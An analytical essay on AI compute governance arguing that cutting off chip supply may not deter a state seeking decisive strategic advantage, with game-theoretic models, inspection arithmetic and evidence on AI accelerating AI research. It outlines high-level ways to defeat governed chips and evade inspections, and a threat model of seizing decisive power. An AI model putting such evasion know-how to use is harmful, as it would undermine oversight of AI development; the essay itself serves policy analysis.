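# Why the threat of losing future AI chips may not deter a bid for decisive advantage

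## What does it mean to punish chip tampering by cutting off supply?

Supply denial is a proposed penalty for tampering with the specialised chips used to build and run AI. Chip makers and their governments would refuse to sell new chips to any buyer that inspectors had caught altering its existing chips. The idea is part of compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the computing power ("compute") it needs.

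Regulators take an interest in hardware because it is easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone can copy. A chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, a property that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) calls excludability. The paper also distinguishes the development of an AI system from its deployment. Training compute is the computing power used during development, when the system learns from very large quantities of data. Deployment compute is the power needed to run the trained model at useful scale, which can mean running many copies at once. An actor might have enough chips for one but not the other.

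### What a governed chip does

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in mechanisms that report on, limit or license its use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A chip might produce a verifiable record of how much computation a training run used, show which other chips it was connected to, or prove that it was still in the country the maker shipped it to. It might also run only with a valid cryptographic licence.

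Much of the required technology is already on the market. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose built-in mechanisms block unauthorised applications. But commercial features of this kind do not usually have to withstand a rich and patient attacker with physical access to the device. The owner of a governed chip has that access, because the chip sits in the owner's own building.

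How much tampering matters depends on who owns the chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies trying to avoid a licence fee or reporting rule will mostly look for flaws in the chip's control software, and existing techniques can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government can also extract secret keys by measuring a chip's power consumption, or disturb its voltage when it checks a licence. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit individual circuits with an ion beam. Ansari doubts that even a state could do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a back door inserted during design or manufacturing, because it would spread through a whole production run. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level attackers as an open problem.

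Designers have responded by settling for tamper-evident hardware instead of tamper-proof hardware. Tamper-proof hardware resists alteration or disables itself when someone tries. Tamper-evident hardware shows an inspector that someone altered it, which is easier to achieve but only useful if inspections take place. CNAS judged that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough wherever occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari recommends the same standard against tampering by states, with inspections modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

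### How inspection would work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how such inspections would work. In his scheme, each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the model it is helping to train. An inspector picks chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, reads the logs and looks for signs of physical interference. Most hardware attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide from an inspector. The inspector does not need to examine every chip, because a single chip from an illicit training run is enough to expose the run.

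The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an owner has *C* chips, uses *n* of them for an illicit run, and each chip so used carries an incriminating trace with probability *w*. One random inspection then exposes the run with probability *nw/C*, and *s* inspections all miss it with probability

(1 − *nw/C*)^*s*.

To catch the run with probability *p*, inspectors therefore need

*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *nw/C*).

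Under Shavit's assumptions about chip speed and logging, catching a run of about 10^25 operations with 90 per cent probability requires roughly 770 inspections a year at an owner with 100,000 chips. Larger runs are easier to find because they occupy more chips.

Shavit's figures, however, are for catching a training run within 30 days of its end, so on the basic schedule the violator may already have its model when the inspector finds the evidence. He notes that inspectors could catch a run in progress by setting a lower threshold and sampling continuously, but that takes more inspections.

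### Why detection needs a penalty behind it

Inspections deter only an actor who expects bad consequences from being caught, and the technical proposals mostly take that expectation for granted. Shavit models the chip owner as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who will cheat only if he can still appear compliant. This assumes that the owner fears exposure, without specifying why. The CNAS study makes a similar assumption in one of the settings for which it estimates development times. According to the summary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), competent states in that setting may try to break the mechanisms "but would face major consequences if caught". Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, state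 the assumption most openly. Their chapter on defending governed chips concentrates on detection and assumes that "various forms of retaliation" can deter any attack that inspectors can detect, leaving the form of the retaliation for later.

The case for tamper-evident chips therefore depends on the penalty, because a seal that reveals tampering protects very little if the owner does not mind being caught.

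Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty after the act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. Scher and colleagues have denial in mind when they propose gathering AI chips into declared facilities, where other states could watch them and, if necessary, disable them quickly. Supply denial, despite its name, is a punishment, because it penalizes the actor later without stopping the illicit training run.

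Cutting off supply also does not affect the actor's installed stock, the chips it already has. It stops only the flow of new chips that the actor buys each year. An actor that has defeated the controls on its installed stock can keep using those chips after deliveries end.

### Why supply denial appeals

The main reason to choose this penalty despite these limits is that almost everyone who wants advanced AI chips depends on the same few firms. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, in Taiwan, has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors that go into them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a lithography machine critical to their production, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the specialised memory. Most of the leading firms are in countries allied with the United States, as O'Gara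 and colleagues point out, so a handful of governments could organise a refusal to sell. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

Cutting off supply also requires no force. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres as last resorts against a state trying to build superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Any of these could start a war. Refusing to sell chips is much less likely to, and the seller can resume deliveries if the buyer stops tampering.

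Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years. They use this to justify looser rules for selling chips than for selling the machines that make them, because a chip adds to the buyer's capacity only for a short time. The short life cycle also strengthens the threat of cutting off supply, since a buyer that cannot replace its chips will fall behind its rivals. But falling behind would still take years, and a training run can take much less time.

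### Which proposals tie chip sales to compliance

Cutting off chip supply to punish tampering is still only a proposal, and fewer people have made it than one might expect. The nearest existing practice is export control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes export controls as already following "a logic of conditional access", but it does not describe access as depending on whether a buyer has tampered with governed chips.

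Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest to proposing supply denial. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states that had not been found compliant with agreed safeguards would not receive the most advanced AI chips until they complied. He also wants auditors to verify that no one has tampered with the AI chips in large data centres, including built-in features such as location tracking. Together, these measures are very nearly supply denial as defined here, because a state would lose its compliant standing and its chip deliveries if an inspector found tampering.

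The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues looks similar, but it makes access to chips depend on membership. Its Article VI forbids any party to sell AI chips unless a central technical body authorises and tracks the sale. By default, the body approves sales to parties and denies sales to everyone else. A state that stays outside the treaty or leaves it can therefore expect to go without new chips, which is meant to encourage states to join. But a party that cheats still gets approval by default, at least until someone acts.

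Other articles set out what happens then. If the treaty's executive council finds a violation, it may demand closer monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the forcible measures already mentioned. Sanctions could easily include a halt to chip deliveries, and the technical body could presumably refuse to authorise a sale, since approval is presumed but not guaranteed. But the draft does not single out lost supply as the penalty for tampering. Requiring a violator to surrender hardware goes further than denying supply, because it covers chips already installed, but it is also much harder to enforce against a state that refuses.

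Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, likewise bases access to high-end hardware on membership. Countries inside his proposed agreement would use export controls to restrict access for countries outside it.

Two of the works that did most to lay out the field discuss related ideas, but neither quite advocates cutting off supply to punish tampering. Shavit proposes no cut-off for violators. He comes closest when he remarks that chip makers might be able to resume sales to markets that governments had closed to them if monitoring could show what buyers did with the chips. That ties supply to verified behaviour, but as a reward for accepting monitoring. Sastry and colleagues provide the premise on which supply denial depends, that sellers can exclude a buyer from compute, and they list "digital norm enforcement" among the ways compute could help to enforce rules. But they say expressly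 that they are not prescribing specific policies, and that they differ among themselves over which of the listed mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

### The argument against relying on it

The threat of losing future chips looks sensible for most violations. A company that disables a meter to save money, or a state that trains a somewhat larger model than the rules allow, will want new chips next year and the year after. Its gain from the violation is modest, while the loss from being cut off grows as its hardware ages.

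The threat of losing future chips may not deter an actor seeking a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals and keep that position. A bid is a deliberate violation meant to win such an advantage. Whether AI could deliver one is disputed, but deterrence depends on what the would-be violator believes, and leaders who command armies could plausibly believe it. O'Gara and colleagues recall Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that whichever nation leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". The remark doesn't establish that he planned a bid, but an actor who took it literally would weigh the loss of future chip deliveries very differently from a company worried about next year's order. Such an actor would also differ from Shavit's covert adversary, since it might not care about appearing compliant once it had won.

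The argument has three steps:

1. A future penalty deters an actor only if the actor expects a future in which the penalty will hurt.
2. A successful bid may remove that future, because the winner may no longer need the sellers' chips, or may be able to force the sellers to deliver them.
3. The threat of supply denial may therefore fail against an actor who expects a bid to succeed, and that is the violation with the highest stakes.

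## Why does a future penalty deter only someone who expects to suffer it?

A penalty deters only those who expect to suffer it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made a similar point about arms control in 1960. The debate over a nuclear test ban was then largely about how to detect secret tests, and he thought it neglected what would happen after detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless it also feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. The consequences he considered ranged from the displeasure of world opinion to military measures by the injured country.

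Iklé took the argument to a wider public in *After Detection—What?* (1961), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that even a very reliable inspection system would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A government that expected AI to put it ahead of all rivals might well think it could do this.

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) recounts how Iklé judged military responses to a broken agreement by where they would leave the violator. Some responses would only restore the balance that existed before the agreement. A violator that expects nothing worse cannot lose by cheating, and Iklé summed up its attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He put more faith in punitive responses, such as a military build-up that would eventually leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Supply denial is punitive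 in this sense, because the violator forgoes chips it would otherwise have bought. But Iklé's case for punishment depends on the injured countries being able to reverse the violator's advantage in the long run, which a bid for decisive advantage is meant to prevent.

He also expected economic and political sanctions to have more effect on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

### What a violator gives up when it cheats

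In a simple repeated game, two parties each receive *c* in every round in which both keep an agreement. A party that cheats while the other complies receives *t*, which is more than *c*, in that round. The other party then stops cooperating for good, which leaves the cheater with *d*, which is less than *c*, in every later round. Each party values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ, called the discount factor, of the same payoff now. A patient party has a discount factor close to 1.

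Compliance is worth *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth *t* + δ*d*/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*t* − *c*)/(*t* − *d*).

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* gives an example with two construction firms that bid for city contracts. Each firm earns 3 per contract if both bid high. A firm that undercuts the other earns 5 once, then both earn 1 per contract in the price war that follows. If the price war never ends, the firms will keep bidding high only if their discount factor is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At 0.75, undercutting yields a discounted average of 2 per contract, so the firms keep their prices up. At 0.25, it yields 4, which is more than the 3 they earn by bidding high, so they undercut.

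The discount factor, δ, can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so at 0.5 the firms expect two contracts on average. The political scientist Robert Axelrod calls this prospect of further dealings the shadow of the future, and Axelrod (2000) stresses that it supports cooperation because the players do not know when the game will end. If they do know, cooperation breaks down, as Slantchev (2004) explains in *Game Theory*. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players cheat in it. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

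A bid adds something that the standard game leaves out, because the violator may be able to end the game by its own move. Suppose that cheating has a 60 per cent chance of putting the violator beyond punishment. Suppose also, to be conservative, that a violator who escapes does no better afterwards than it would have done under the agreement, and so continues to receive 3 per round. The future loss of 2 per round then counts for only 40 per cent of its former weight. If *q* is the chance of escape, the condition becomes

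δ ≥ (*t* − *c*)/[(*t* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)(*c* − *d*)].

With *q* = 0.6, the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 2/2.8, or about 0.71, so the parties must expect the relationship to last about three and a half rounds instead of two.

The calculation so far places no value on winning. If victory brings more than about 4.3 per round, no discount factor below 1 will sustain the agreement, because the average payoff from winning and losing then exceeds the payoff from compliance in every future round. Above that threshold, patience no longer helps to preserve the agreement as it normally would, because a patient violator also cares more about the lasting benefits of winning.

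*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a game in which two governments each choose whether to pause or advance an AI programme. Each prefers a mutual pause to a race, but would most like to advance while the other pauses. The model treats a late breakout as "absorbing", meaning that no later move can undo or punish it. The paper presents this as a restriction that keeps the game small, but it is also a fair description of what a bidder hopes for. In such a game, monitoring helps only if detection and response both come before the breakout.

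The length of the punishment also matters. Slantchev analyses a game with payoffs in the same proportions as the contractors', in which players punish cheating by refusing to cooperate for a fixed number of rounds and then forgive. One round of punishment is never enough to deter cheating, however patient the players are. Two rounds are enough if the discount factor is at least 0.62, and the requirement falls towards 0.5 as the punishment lengthens. Being able to resume chip deliveries easily therefore weakens the threat, because a violator that expects a quick pardon has less to fear.

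Experiments broadly support the theory, but the effect is much weaker among inexperienced players. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played games of this kind for money. It estimates that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 per cent would increase cooperation in the opening round from 20 to 81 per cent among people who had already played many such games, but only from 49 to 62 per cent among people playing for the first time. People therefore seem to learn partly through experience to take future rounds into account. Laboratory subjects are an imperfect guide to governments, but a government considering a bid would have no earlier bids to learn from.

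### How likely must success be before a bid pays?

The repeated game shows why the future loss shrinks, but a simpler calculation is better for asking which bids the threat would stop. Let *s* be the chance that a bid succeeds and *W* the value of success, measured against what the actor would have had by complying. Let *L* be the value of the chip supply that a violator would lose, and *p* the chance that it actually loses it, which depends both on detection and on the sellers' resolve. Assume that a winner escapes the penalty. The bid then has an expected value of

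*sW* − (1 − *s*)*pL*.

An actor that goes by expected value will refrain only if this is zero or less, which means that supply denial deters the bid only while

*s* ≤ *pL*/(*W* + *pL*).

The following figures are illustrations in arbitrary units, not estimates of anything.

| Prize, *W* | Value of lost supply, *L* | Chance of penalty, *p* | Highest chance of success at which the threat deters |
|---|---|---|---|
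| 400 | 100 | 0.8 | 16.7% |
| 400 | 100 | 1.0 | 20.0% |
| 400 | 200 | 0.8 | 28.6% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 0.8 | 2.0% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.8 | 3.8% |

If the prize is four times as valuable as the lost supply, an actor that thinks it has a one-in-five chance of success will go ahead. If the prize is forty times as valuable, a chance of about one in fifty is enough. Making the penalty certain adds little deterrence, and doubling it adds less than one might hope. To deter an actor that thinks it has an even chance of success, the expected penalty *pL* would have to be as large as the prize. With *p* at 0.8, that means an *L* of 500 in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

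The winner's escape from the penalty makes little difference when the penalty is modest, but a great deal when it is heavy. If winners suffered the penalty as well, the threshold would be *pL*/*W*, which is 20 per cent in the case where the formula above gives 16.7. The low threshold in that case is therefore mainly due to the size of the prize. But if *L* is 500 and *W* is 400, a penalty that winners also had to bear would deter every bid, however confident the bidder, whereas one that winners escape fails once the chance of success exceeds 50 per cent. Raising *L* to 5,000 lifts that threshold only to about 91 per cent, and no finite penalty that winners escape deters an actor that is certain of winning. This assumes that the escape is complete, which it would not be for a winner that still needed new chips to run its model.

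The same calculation applies to nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a state tempted to strike first. With probability π, the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal and brings a gain of *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and inflicts damage *D*. Ignoring the cost of the strike itself, the attacker breaks even when π equals *D*/(*V* + *D*), which is the threshold for a bid with *D* in place of *pL*. Nuclear threats deter because *D* is enormous and π is usually small. With supply denial, the threatened loss is future chip deliveries rather than cities. The paper also concludes that no second strike would be credible in a race for artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most tasks), because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. That conclusion follows from the model's definition of victory, and a less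 complete victory would leave the loser some means of retaliating.

We also can't assume that *p* is high. Iklé predicted that the injured country might not risk its other policies merely to counter "an accomplished evasion". Forty years later, Roberts found that states seldom do much about cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Cutting off chip supply would require cooperation from several governments and their firms, some of which might have good customers in the violating country.

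### Why the penalty cannot simply grow to match the prize

If the threshold is too low, sellers have limited room to threaten something worse, because they can withhold only what the buyer would otherwise have bought. Accident law has a similar problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms who may cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because a court cannot collect the rest. In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care to prevent accidents when the law makes them liable for any harm they cause. As their assets grow, they begin to take care, and then take more.

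Shavell's example of an electric utility is closer to a bid for decisive advantage. The firm has $100 million in assets and might build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. It may build the plant even when the expected harm to others exceeds the benefit, because it can't lose more than it has. A court may award more than that, but the excess doesn't affect the firm's decision.

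The comparison is imperfect in one respect. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists had used "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, although an offender who cannot pay differs from one who is never caught. A bidder combines the two problems. If it fails, the sellers can punish it only up to the value of its future chip supply. If it succeeds, they may know who did it but be unable to punish it. A richer actor with larger chip orders has more to lose, which eases the first problem but not the second.

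Increasing a financial penalty beyond what an offender can pay does not deter them further. Shavell considers supplementing it with direct safety regulation, which does not depend on the offender's ability to pay, and criminal punishment, which takes away something other than money.

### The ordinary cheat and the bidder

Supply denial can still deter a company that will need chips later. Suppose the company that disables a meter to save money saves 20 and values its future supply at 100. It will still need chips whether or not its scheme succeeds, so it suffers the penalty either way. Even if the sellers acted on only one such violation in four, the expected loss of 25 would exceed the gain. With *p* at 0.8, the threat deters any violation worth less than 80, and doubling *L* doubles that limit to 160.

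This company and a bidder differ in what they want, which a test of their hardware will not reveal. An official American study, *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), treats the value of evasion to the evader separately from the probability of detection. Inspectors can raise the probability of detection by working harder, but they have much less influence over how much an actor stands to gain by evading them.

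The same distinction should affect how one reads a good record of compliance. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement because they mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Other scholars had inferred from the same record that enforcement is unimportant. The paper compares that inference to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes without asking how difficult the music was. In its model of tariffs, only two periods of retaliation were needed to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefits as the cuts became deeper. Even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

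People could misread a few years without violations under a regime of governed chips in the same way. Those years would be evidence that the threat of lost supply deters companies that expect modest gains, or perhaps that few of them were tempted. They would provide very little evidence about an actor that had not yet seen an opening for a bid.

Governments could not easily tell the two kinds of violator apart in advance and tailor their threats to each. Writing about the Soviet Union in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, Averch (1963) warned that even with adequate inspection, it might be difficult to tell whether a country sought superiority or stable deterrence. Early tampering with AI chips could be similarly ambiguous, because a violator might disable a meter either to dodge a fee or to hide the start of a decisive training run.

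### The chance that matters is the one the violator believes in

The *s* in the formula is the violator's own estimate of its chance of success. If a bid has a 1 per cent chance of success but a leader puts it at 30 per cent, the threat in the first row of the table will not deter that leader. The bid will most likely fail, but a failed bid could still be dangerous. An actor that underrates its chances may also hold back from a bid that would have succeeded.

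Belief may matter a good deal with AI because nobody has yet seen it deliver a decisive advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how a government might reassure others about its AI programme, predicts that security officials will become more concerned with such an advantage as AI improves, even if it remains deeply uncertain whether one is technically possible. The paper is about states that fear a rival's victory, but officials who come to believe a rival could win this way will presumably start to wonder whether they could too.

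A threat can therefore deter on average and still fail. If nine of ten governments think a bid has a 5 per cent chance of success and the tenth thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, their average estimate is 8.5 per cent. That is below the 16.7 per cent threshold, yet the tenth government bids. An average effect is enough for most policies, such as a tax that discourages nine smokers in ten. But one government's bid might decide the outcome for everyone, so the threat has to deter the most optimistic government that has the means to bid.

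*The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kangas, 2023) models a large population in which some players reciprocate and others always cheat. Punishing the cheats more heavily lowers the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread, but each increase has less effect than the last, and some cheats remain even under extreme sanctions. The parallel with a bid for decisive advantage is loose, because the model's cheats follow a fixed strategy, but the result suggests that making the penalty more severe would bring diminishing returns.

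### Are leaders too cautious to try?

The 2 per cent threshold probably overstates the danger from long shots, because it assumes that leaders maximise expected value. According to the formula, an actor with *W* at 4,000 and a 5 per cent chance of success should bid, since the expected gain of 200 exceeds the expected loss of 76. But most governments would surely hesitate before an illicit project with a 95 per cent chance of failure, and few leaders are likely to stake everything on a single attempt.

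Giving losses extra weight accounts for caution in the calculation. A leader who counts every loss twice behaves as though *L* had doubled, which raises the threshold from 16.7 to 28.6 per cent for the smaller prize and from 2.0 to 3.8 per cent for the larger. The leader would have to count losses fifty times as heavily as gains to hold back from the larger prize at even odds.

The objection also wrongly assumes that a state whose bid fails would lose everything. If supply denial is the only penalty, the state gets no new chips but keeps its territory, its government and the chips it already has. Leaders who would never risk a nuclear war may well risk losing access to new chips. If failure also brought military retaliation, leaders would have much more reason for caution, but most of the deterrence would then come from the military threat.

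A leader who fears that a rival will win first may not see refraining as the cautious choice. If success would avert an expected loss of *F* from a rival's victory, then *F* adds to the prize, and the threshold falls to *pL*/(*W* + *F* + *pL*). With *W* and *F* both at 400, it drops from 16.7 to about 9 per cent. Aarne and Petrie consider the same incentive in treaty design, asking which agreement would give the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race.

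*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people become less careful when they are losing. Players repeatedly chose between a safe action, which cost 1 and moved them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which moved them a step and a half. The prize was 4 for each round and 100 for winning the race, and the game lasted nine rounds on average. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe action. The stakes were trivial next to those of a government, but a bid for decisive advantage also becomes tempting when the final prize is much larger than the gains along the way.

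Leaders might also hold back because they fear the AI itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which self-interest can favour a moratorium once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy, although it finds that the room for this currently appears limited. A leader who held back for that reason would do so even without a threat to the chip supply.

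Past agreements give the objection its best support, but only under certain conditions. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) concludes from three case studies that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely to last when policy-makers have long time horizons, when they do not see relative material gains as relevant, and when cheating is hard to conceal. Good inspections could make cheating hard to conceal for governed chips, but the other two conditions describe leaders who are not considering a bid. A leader who believed a bid had a 60 per cent chance of success would have to weigh losses more than seven times as heavily as gains for the threat in the first row of the table to deter them.

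## Could one illicit training run give a lasting advantage?

The argument against relying on supply denial assumes that a bid could succeed, or at least that a leader could think so. For one illicit training run to bring a lasting advantage, four things would have to happen in turn:

1. The run produces a model much stronger than any that rivals have.
2. That model speeds up further AI research.
3. The resulting lead grows faster than rivals can copy or steal it.
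4. The lead becomes power that rivals cannot resist.

The chance of lasting success is the product of four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier links have held, so modest doubts about each link reduce it quickly. If every link has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain has a 41 per cent chance. That falls to 24 per cent at 70 per cent per link, and to about 6 per cent at 50. The table below gives the opinions of three invented observers.

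| Observer | Stronger model | Faster research | Growing lead | Irresistible power | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 70% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 90% | 70% | 40% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Enthusiast | 95% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 41.9% |

In the earlier calculation, when the prize was worth four times the lost supply, the threat deterred anyone who put the chance of success below 16.7 per cent, which includes the sceptic and the moderate. When the prize was worth forty times the lost supply, the threshold was 2 per cent, so the threat would deter only the sceptic.

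Multiplying the links' separate probabilities can also make the chain look weaker than it is, because the links tend to hold or fail together. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI research turns out to be easy to automate, in which case each link independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, and that otherwise each has a 30 per cent chance. Each link then has a 48 per cent chance overall, and multiplying four of these together gives about 5 per cent. But the chance that all four hold is 0.3 × 0.9^4 + 0.7 × 0.3^4, or about 20 per cent, which is roughly four times as high.

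### How large would the run have to be?

Nobody has yet trained a model that gives a decisive advantage, so the size of the run is a guess. For illustration, we can assume 10^26 operations, ten times as many as in Shavit's example of an illicit run.

Many owners of installed chips could carry out a run of that size. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, around 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022. A run of 10^26 operations would then occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. An actor that already had 100,000 such chips could use about a third of them and would need no new deliveries. If better algorithms made training ten times as efficient, 3,200 chips would be enough, and by Shavit's formula inspectors would need at least ten times as many inspections for the same chance of catching the run.

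These figures make a bid look easier than it would be, because they leave out the compute a developer needs for the experiments that lead to its training methods. A bidder that lacked those methods would have to steal them or find them itself, which would take chips and time before the decisive run began.

The run would also have to produce a better model than rivals already have. An effective agreement would make that easier by holding rivals back. If everyone else stopped at 10^25 operations, a run ten times as large would very probably yield a better model. But the first link requires a *much* better model, and it is hard to predict how large the improvement would be. A leading developer that broke an agreement would have a good chance of training such a model, while a state that started well behind would have to catch up first.

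### Does AI already speed up AI research?

The second link has the most evidence, nearly all of it from the last months of 2026. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the internal data of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the study, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

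METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

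METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*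 (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

If overall progress doubled in speed, that would imply a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier growth, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total while compute grew at its old rate. If they had supplied two thirds, the figure would be 2.5 times. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

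Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra thinks the required speed-up may be about 10 times after several months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

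Such self-reports are somewhat suspect. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI multiplied their code output by eight, then under the same sort of model they would be only √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The gain would be even smaller if much of the new code was long-winded or barely useful.

Cotra's model is also less encouraging for a bidder than for Anthropic. An actor with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of the compute for experiments would improve its algorithms only half as fast. The illicit run might produce an excellent automated researcher but leave the bidder with too few chips to test its ideas.

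Forecasters reacted strongly to METR's study. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the model used by their group, the AI Futures Project, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely to arrive in 2027, assuming developers do not deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. Their extrapolation methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

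In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), from the same group, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at only about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped to write. By July they thought the figure was closer to 75 per cent. The November update puts the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of that scenario. The measures are different, so the shift is less dramatic than it looks, but it still shows how quickly informed opinion on this link can change. Cotra's argument starts from METR's study, and the forecasters call it their biggest single influence, so METR, Cotra and the November forecast should not be counted as three separate pieces of evidence.

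In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, estimated that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

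AI's weak spots limit how much it can speed up research as a whole. If a quarter of the work must continue at human speed, research cannot become more than four times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly.

OpenAI's uneven results are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can double the pace of a company that has excellent researchers and plenty of chips while still being unable to do the most important work alone. The speed-up at Anthropic also came from experienced staff using a succession of models, so it is only indirect evidence about what one clandestine run would achieve. A bidder's rivals could meanwhile speed up their research with their own AI, so the bidder's advantage would depend on how much more the illicit model helps than everyone else's models do.

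### Can rivals copy or steal the lead?

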